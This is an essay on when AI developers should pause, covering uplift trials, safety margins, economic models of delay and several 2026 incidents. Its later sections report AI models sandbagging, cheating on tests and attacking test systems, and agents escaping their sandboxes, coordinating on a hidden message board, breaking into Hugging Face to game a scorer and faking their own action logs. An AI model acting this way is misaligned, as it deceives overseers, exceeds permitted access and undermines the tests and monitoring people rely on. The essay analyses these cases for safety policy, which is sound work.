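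The trial also could not have produced a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, the trial could not have reached it either, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. An experiment like this can help show that a model is safe but not that it is dangerous.

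Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and said it might remove the extra protections if further testing cleared the model. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The new protections included classifiers, separate AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of weapons advice. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, and someone might notice.

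The release could go ahead without a pause largely because Anthropic had started work on the safeguards one model early.

### OpenAI's precautionary rating

OpenAI reached a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software. It rated the system High for biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could give that much help.

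Its test results were mixed as well. The model scored below the median expert's 42% on finding faults in laboratory procedures. On questions about obscure practical know-how, it scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but did not exceed the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

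OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models were already close to the High level, and several later improvements that each looked minor could together push a model past it without any one test showing when. This reasoning applies to any trigger based on tests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5, released in August, the same rating in nearly the same words.

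### The laboratory trial

Planning trials don't test laboratory work, where novices might be expected to fail. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory study in which eight people carried out basic procedures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with AI did no better than people without it, though everyone did surprisingly well. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one of seven developers, Anthropic, as having reported a trial with human participants. Anthropic later co-sponsored a much larger study through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

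Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that study from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

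The participants could work in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

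Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, if AI help had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the study would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take more than 600 participants.

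Finer measures suggest a small benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just under 2.8, the limit Anthropic had considered acceptable. Success at a laboratory task is different from the grade on a written plan, but the trial is mild evidence that Opus 4 was within that limit.

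The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. But the models also gave bad advice, especially about which pieces of DNA to use. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and the think tank RAND reanalyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If wrong answers were part of what held the novices back, the same trial might come out differently today.

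Jia, Bostock and Mak also doubt that inexperience offers much protection, because the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills (*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, 2026). Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial took about eight months from first session to publication. Anthropic says it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity" partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished. In July 2026 it was still treating a newer model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, though not new ones, and it kept the ASL-3 protections in place.

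### Trials at a desk

AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. The study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

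The 95% interval for Zhang's figure runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so its lower end is almost exactly the upper end of the laboratory estimate. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is probably real. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. In early 2026, someone could cite Zhang's trial as a reason to sound the alarm or the laboratory trial as a reason to wait.

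In November 2026, the developer Reflection ran a smaller trial to estimate how much risk releasing its model Beam would add. It compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model, as they planned how to reconstruct a virus. This measures marginal risk more directly than a comparison with the internet does, but it would miss danger that both models share. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that the study involved no laboratory work and covered only one pathogen.

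### Why tests err in both directions

A test understates danger when the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, so OpenAI treats its test results as lower bounds. Novices may also fail to draw out a model's abilities. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, and 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a picture to a model. A more skillful attacker might get more help, though participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

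A model might also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses this behavior, known as "sandbagging". One possible motive, according to Kumari's account of the report in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, is to improve the model's chances of release. To sandbag reliably, a model has to recognize that it is being tested.

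Models increasingly recognize tests. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it breaks rules when it has the opportunity. The testers therefore hardly ever saw how the model behaves when it hasn't considered that it might be in a test, so good behavior in such tests is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The figure doesn't show that the model hid a dangerous ability, or even that it behaved differently in 96% of cases.

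Anthropic also used a measure that comes closer to the effect on behavior. It looked for signs in Mythos 5.2's internal workings that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, which anyone would need to know to correct the test results.

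The effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, but the newer model looked safer when told what the testers were measuring, which is what people fear.

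OpenAI researchers compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six heeded warnings less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

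How often the models heeded the warning depended on which test they thought they were taking. Those that guessed correctly heeded it 61% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, so it could still be used to rank models even though its scores didn't accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

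Tests overstate danger when skill at the test doesn't carry over to the real task, as with virology questions and laboratory work. Cheating can also inflate a score. UK AISI gave five leading models hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five broke them, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some looked up the answer online, which reveals little about their ability to hack. Others attacked the systems running the test. A tester might discard such a run as invalid, but the attack may itself be a sign of danger.

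### Safety margins

Developers can allow for these errors by acting before a test result reaches the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's two limits for the planning trial, 2.8 and 5, left such a margin. The right margin depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, and how long it takes to get results and to build safeguards.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test and models gain 3 points a month. The developer tests every two months, then needs one month to analyze the results and three more to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test and gains 18 points in the six months before the safeguards are ready. The alarm level therefore has to be 62 or lower. If the test can also understate a model's ability by up to 5 points, the alarm level has to be 57 or lower.

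Changing one assumption at a time gives these alarm levels:

| Assumption | Highest safe alarm level |
|---|---|
| As described | 57 |
| The developer tests every month | 60 |
| The developer has built the safeguards in advance | 66 |
| Models gain 6 points a month | 39 |
| The test has no error but takes eight months | 41 |

The last row shows why slow studies like the laboratory trial are poorly suited to giving timely warning. A perfectly accurate test that takes eight months needs a wider margin than a rough one that takes a month, because the model keeps improving while researchers run the test. Slow studies are still worth doing, since they can show whether the quick tests measure the right thing.

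Regular testing fails if ability jumps between tests. Opus 4's ratio was a full point above Sonnet 3.7's, and another increase that large would have put the next model at about 3.5, well past the lower limit. OpenAI reduces this risk by running some of its tests while a model is in training.

A wide margin also means more time under a false alarm. If the alarm is set at 57 and a model improves by a steady 3 points a month, it spends nearly eight months above the alarm level before it becomes dangerous at 80. Engineers need most of that time if they start building safeguards when the alarm is triggered. But if the alarm halts training, the model stays below 80 and may never become dangerous, and the developer loses what it might have gained from a better model.

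### Late proof and constant alarms

The biology case seems to support an early trigger. More than a year after Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, nobody had confirmed it. Researchers can't ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter, and the best substitute was too small and used models that companies had already replaced. Anyone who waits for confirmed capability before acting might therefore get no confirmation until a novice has built a weapon. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was not acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs".

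But the same facts count against a pause at that point. Once a model passes the quick tests, more capable successors nearly always will too, and the developer can't rule out the danger for any of them. A pause triggered by these tests would therefore apply to nearly every later model, whether or not it was dangerous. If Anthropic's rule in May 2025 had required a halt until the company could show that Opus 4 lacked the ability, the halt might well have lasted through 2026. Karnofsky drew on this ambiguity when he argued against promising to pause unilaterally.

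Inconclusive evidence can still change a decision if the trigger is how likely the danger is instead of whether anyone can rule it out. Suppose that before the laboratory trial someone saw a 20% chance that AI tripled a novice's odds of success and an 80% chance that it made no difference. If AI did triple the odds, the trial had about a 27% chance of missing the effect. If AI made no difference, the trial had about a 95% chance of finding no significant effect. After the result, the 20% should fall to about 7%. If a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for pausing is about 9%, so the result would change the decision from pausing to continuing. For a doubling of the odds, which the trial was more likely to miss, the 20% would fall only to about 14%, which is still high enough to pause.

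The ambiguity is a much better argument for early safeguards than for an early halt. Anthropic says it put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, and mistakenly blocking some legitimate biology questions does far less damage than stopping all work on a model. Supporters of an early pause can answer that this argument holds only for dangers that have safeguards. A classifier can block a user's request for weapons advice but offers much less protection against a model that attacks other computers, unprompted, while carrying out an innocent request.

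How long it takes to determine whether a model is dangerous also depends on the type of danger. Testers can let a model attack real software in an isolated test environment, which is how OpenAI could confirm Astra's hacking ability within weeks. In biology they have to rely on harmless substitutes, and by the time they have an answer, newer models may have replaced the one they tested.

How a model will behave may be the hardest question to settle, because testing a model can change its behavior. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning that the model writes out. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. More tests of the same kind may then add little evidence, and a developer that has promised to pause until it can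 rule out misbehavior may have no way to end the pause.

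## What a mistaken pause costs

The case for an early trigger holds only if a mistaken pause does little harm and the developer can undo it. That depends on the kind of pause. One company might halt part of its work for two weeks, as OpenAI did with some of Astra's training. Several companies or governments might agree to halt training for some months. Or governments might ban frontier training indefinitely. Many objections that are strong against a ban are weak against a two-week halt, though people often raise them against both.

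### Benefits that arrive later

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might one day prevent many such deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Suppose AI will eventually prevent 1% of deaths. Each day of delay would then lead to 1,700 deaths that AI could have prevented, and a two-week halt that delays the benefits by the full two weeks would lead to about 24,000. The halt would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of an accident that killed all eight billion people by more than about three in a million. If the accident would kill ten million people, the halt would have to lower its chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. A one-year ban would lead to about 620,000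 preventable deaths and would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 13,000.

A short pause would probably delay medical progress by less than the length of the pause, because researchers could keep using existing models. The pause Hendrycks wants would also exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold. According to Constantin, Hendrycks claims that the leading companies, apart from Google, have few people working on healthcare because their revenue comes from coding. But general models also help medical researchers, so a long pause would probably delay some cures.

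Customers would also lose services. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a company that puts all its computing power into safety research for 7.5 months and then returns to its normal path of development. Its customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. In a stricter plan, meant to work even if safety research is about 30% less productive than expected, they lose 13%, including everything from the first two years. The stricter plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The result depends mostly on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

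### Growth against catastrophe

Economists have modeled how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. In his model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, and the ratio rises as people get richer.

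How long people should use AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and the coefficient is one, people should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, because consumption would grow 55-fold. With a coefficient of two, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start in either case.

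Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking to get AI at all:

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | AI only raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

People who are already rich gain little from becoming much richer, but they still gain a lot from living longer. So the answer depends on risk aversion and on whether AI would save lives. Jones compares using AI with never using it, which is much more relevant to a permanent ban than to a company deciding whether to pause over a worrying test result. He notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to pauses. Houlden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, a pause is better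 in some cases.

In his model of delay, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, since medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence today or never, launching it would increase average life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that limit would fall to 33%.

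He then lets safety research lower the risk over time. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r the rate at which research lowers that chance, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the result is negative. For example:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
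|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

These results depend on how fast safety work progresses. If progress is very slow, people die while they wait and the risk falls only a little. If it is very fast, the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only when the pace is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

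The mathematician Olle Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". The paper is severely restricted because it counts only the interests of people alive today. In 2003, Bostrom himself found that someone who also counts future generations could favor even a very long delay if it lowered the risk of extinction. He also concedes that a breakthrough against aging that didn't need superintelligence could make it sensible to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years.

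But even on his assumptions, the best plan often includes a pause. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build that system quickly and then wait months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system passes and wait longer if it keeps failing. Using test results as the trigger in this way does better than any delay fixed in advance.

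### Learning by waiting or by using

Two models of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions because their assumptions about learning differ. In the first, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), industries decide when to replace an old technology with a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In the paper's example, the chance of disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries that have adopted the technology by then can't switch back.

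In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster lowers the chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. It is therefore best to adopt the new technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then speed up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Adoption should start more slowly for a more powerful technology because it could do more damage. The model assumes that people are indifferent to risk itself, so this caution comes entirely from irreversible harm and the prospect of learning more.

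The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover AI's harms only by using it, so a pause in use also delays finding out whether it is harmful. Suppose a year's use brings a benefit of 1, but there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 5. The first year then loses 0.5 on average, but people learn whether AI is harmful. If society can stop using a harmful system, the second year is worth 0.7 on average, so AI is worth trying unless people discount the second year too heavily. If society can't stop, the second year loses another 0.5 on average, and it is better not to start.

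A false alarm that delays the release of a reversible product also delays learning what the product does, which is easy to overlook. A halt in training delays this learning less, because everyone can keep learning from models already in use. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats. For an engineered pandemic, use is a terrible way to learn about the danger, and Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions fit better.

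### Ground lost to rivals

In September 2026, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto. The New Indian Express reports that he also argued casting doubt on AI could benefit China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". China's state-run Global Times, by contrast, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and to shut the country out of AI governance.

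Trump's objection is serious if a rival is close behind. The Global Times has a point about the order of Amodei's plan, in which democracies agree on terms before approaching China. Governments could avoid that problem by negotiating together from the start. Neither objection has much force against one company's two-week halt.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a leading country could pause before a rival overtook it. The rival advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up ideas from the leader. During the pause, the rival slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to pick up. If diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month and starts out u times as fast as the rival's own research, the rival catches up in about ln(1 + u)/δ months.

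In Gan's scenario, again based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The catch-up time depends mainly on how much of the rival's progress comes from copying. A two-week halt shortens the leader's lead by at most two weeks. Leads among companies are smaller. Bostrom puts the front-runner's lead at a few months and says it is unclear who is ahead. A company that stopped all its work for months would probably lose first place.

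Gan also finds that a country can raise the world's risk by making its own companies safer. If the rival keeps racing, a limit on monthly risk slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the rival can then catch up. This is a problem for capability triggers, which also tend to slow companies late. Bostrom favors a late pause because researchers learn most then. He is probably right when the leader is comfortably ahead, but Gan's warning matters more when the lead is small.

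A coordinated halt avoids much of this problem. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 27% if both pause for a year while continuing their safety research. The improvement depends heavily on the assumption that all danger ends once the first country has safely built AI that outperforms top human experts. With a two-year pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if the danger continues until the second country finishes too.

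### A jump when work resumes

Chips and better methods can accumulate during a pause, so companies may advance faster when they resume than they did before the pause, an effect known as an overhang. Bostrom warns that this burst could be riskier than steady progress, and that society would have had less practice with weaker systems.

Gan's equations give a rough idea of the size of the jump. Computing power doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with its square root. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in every field. If a company stops at the beginning of that period and later resumes at full speed, the figures change as follows:

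| Length of pause | Speed of research on resuming | Time needed after resuming |
|---|---|---|
| None | normal | 18 months |
| 2 weeks | 3% faster | 17.7 months |
| 3 months | 19% faster | 16.1 months |
| 1 year | 2 times as fast | 11.2 months |
| 5 years | 32 times as fast | 1 month |

So a year's pause would delay the end point by only about five months, and people would have seven months less to adapt along the way. The last row is an extreme case because it assumes computing power grows about a thousandfold during a five-year ban, when companies would probably have less reason to buy chips. But Gan leaves out better methods, which would make the jump larger. No company has paused for long enough to test any of this.

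A regulator could prevent much of the jump by controlling how work resumes. After a one-year pause, a company could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power on research instead of half, and use the rest for safety work or customers. Someone would have to enforce that limit after the pause ends, when companies are most eager to catch up. The problem is negligible for a two-week pause.

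### Lost credibility

Karnofsky feared that a company pausing on weak evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when pausing would help.

Some loss of trust seems hard to avoid, because even a good trigger can stop many safe models. In the invented example of 1,000 models, it stops about 11 safe models for every dangerous one. Suppose each false alarm makes people 5% less likely to heed the next warning. After 11 false alarms, they are 57% as likely to heed a real warning as they were at the start. If each false alarm makes them only 1% less likely, they are still 90% as likely.

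Nobody has measured whether a mistaken pause in AI development would make people less likely to heed later warnings. The best evidence may come from tornado warnings in the United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different rates of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths when a tornado struck.

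That is a large effect, but everyone can see when a tornado hasn't come. If a company pauses, fixes a weakness and resumes, the public can't easily tell whether the alarm was false. The 2023 open letter is mildly reassuring. Companies ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later many people in the industry were calling for a slowdown.

The loss is likely to be small if the halt is brief and the companies state the reason for it and the fix. It is larger if many companies join and the halt leaves their customers worse off. A ban would be worst, because its supporters would stake their reputation on one decision and could probably never prove that it had been necessary.

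### Powers that outlast the danger

Hodak warned that enforcing a ban on training would require an exhaustive surveillance state. A company can stop its own work for two weeks without any new state powers. For a coordinated halt lasting months, Bostrom suggests that inspectors could check whether the largest data centers were idle, which would intrude on a few companies but not on the public.

How much surveillance an agreement needs also depends on whether the aim is to deter cheating or to prevent every violation. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides keep a pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches about 32%, which is far short of exhaustive surveillance. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, so people who think a single violation could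 end in catastrophe will want much more surveillance.

Monitoring also has to become stricter as a pause goes on, because growing computing power leaves inspectors less time to notice a rival catching up. A rival that could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause needs only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. With Gan's numbers, the agreement is worth the cost of monitoring for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, that rises to almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never gets started. Gan counts only the money, so any loss of privacy or military secrecy is extra.

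Hodak's warning is therefore strongest against a long ban. Bostrom imagines an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can build dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then have to watch nearly everyone or give up enforcing the pause.

Governments may also keep the powers after the danger has passed. In 2001, Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators collect business records in secret and was due to expire in 2005. Congress kept renewing the section, with changes, and it didn't expire until 2020, about 14 years later than planned. Bostrom describes how a temporary ban could become permanent in the same way. Each time the end date arrives, the people in charge may have good reasons to wait a little longer, especially if they are healthy and comfortable.

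### Does an early trigger need the precautionary principle?

Critics often treat early triggers as an application of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious possible harm even when the evidence for it is uncertain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die without it. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give guidance only because people noticed some risks and overlooked others.

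The objection works well against anyone who would ban AI because they can't rule out a disaster, since they also can't rule out that the ban would lead to one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity's survival, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it may increase them. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and to raise it otherwise.

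Philosophers have answered Sunstein by narrowing the precautionary principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst case only under conditions adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and must care little about gains beyond the outcome they can guarantee. The other options must realistically be able to lead to unacceptable outcomes.

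A two-week halt over a realistic danger can meet Gardiner's conditions, because nobody gives up much by waiting. A ban has trouble meeting the condition that people care little about the gains they give up. In Jones's results, people with a risk-aversion coefficient of two or three care little about the extra gains when AI only makes them richer, but they care a great deal if it also halves the death rate. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases therefore can't use Gardiner's principle to support a ban.

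Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that a precaution must not itself be something the same version of the principle would forbid. Among the precautions that pass this test, he prefers those with the fewest bad side effects. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to stop a model, the mere possibility that a worldwide ban would lead to dictatorship is enough to stop the ban. If the standard is a realistic path to catastrophe, supported by some evidence, a short halt passes easily. A coordinated halt of some months probably passes too, if it has an end date and limited inspections. Steel's preference for fewer side effects also favors pausing only the risky part of the work when that is enough.

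The argument from unequal errors can support an early trigger without any form of the precautionary principle. It compares the losses from a false alarm with those from a missed danger, so it already counts the risks of pausing, as Sunstein demands. But it needs a rough probability, and experts' estimates may differ a hundredfold. Gardiner's conditions are useful when estimates differ that much, but they support a pause only while the losses from waiting are small. A developer that halts because it can't rule out a danger therefore has to justify the halt again if it goes on for months.

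## What happened when triggers were reached in 2026

No training pause that OpenAI announced in 2026 lasted for months. The longest delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, less than six weeks after the company found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes that summer as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, though the company had already halted some internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI restored limited access once it had new tests and closer monitoring.

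OpenAI's four main decisions between July and September rested on different kinds of evidence:

| Decision | Evidence at the time | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | Some training of the latest models, for two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules, until it met them |
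| Late September | An agent in training had reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, until 1 October |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's safety standards | Release of that model |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it didn't intend to release. In many of the training exercises, the models' agents (copies that carry out tasks with software tools) were meant to have no internet access and no way to contact each other, but some agents managed both. By late May, a team at the company had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI now thinks it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

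Work continued at the time. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI's security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the service. The response leaders didn't understand the significance of the message board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, and the company connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day.

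OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had an impossible hacking exercise and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored it. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the right answers. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises, and that those 198 made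 up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to base a pause on such transcripts.

METR focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. Its investigators did not examine the earlier signs in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's remedies, so most of the evidence on these comes from OpenAI. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it.

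### Harm before the alarm

The break-in came 27 days before OpenAI's warning about Astra. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage, and some Sol agents also took part. OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Its framework required safeguards for High models before release, but these agents were running in an internal test. A trigger set at Critical would probably not have covered them, nor would one that applied only to release.

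The agents' behavior mattered at least as much as their skill. Some recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual protections for customers to these tests. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems, and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

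People who favor an early trigger can point to late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet. Halting the training runs then might have prevented the break-in more than six weeks later. But a developer sees many odd results in training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar signs it had already investigated and found harmless. We can't tell from one missed warning how many false alarms a rule strict enough to catch it would have produced.

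The damage was small compared with the disasters people fear from AI. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace.

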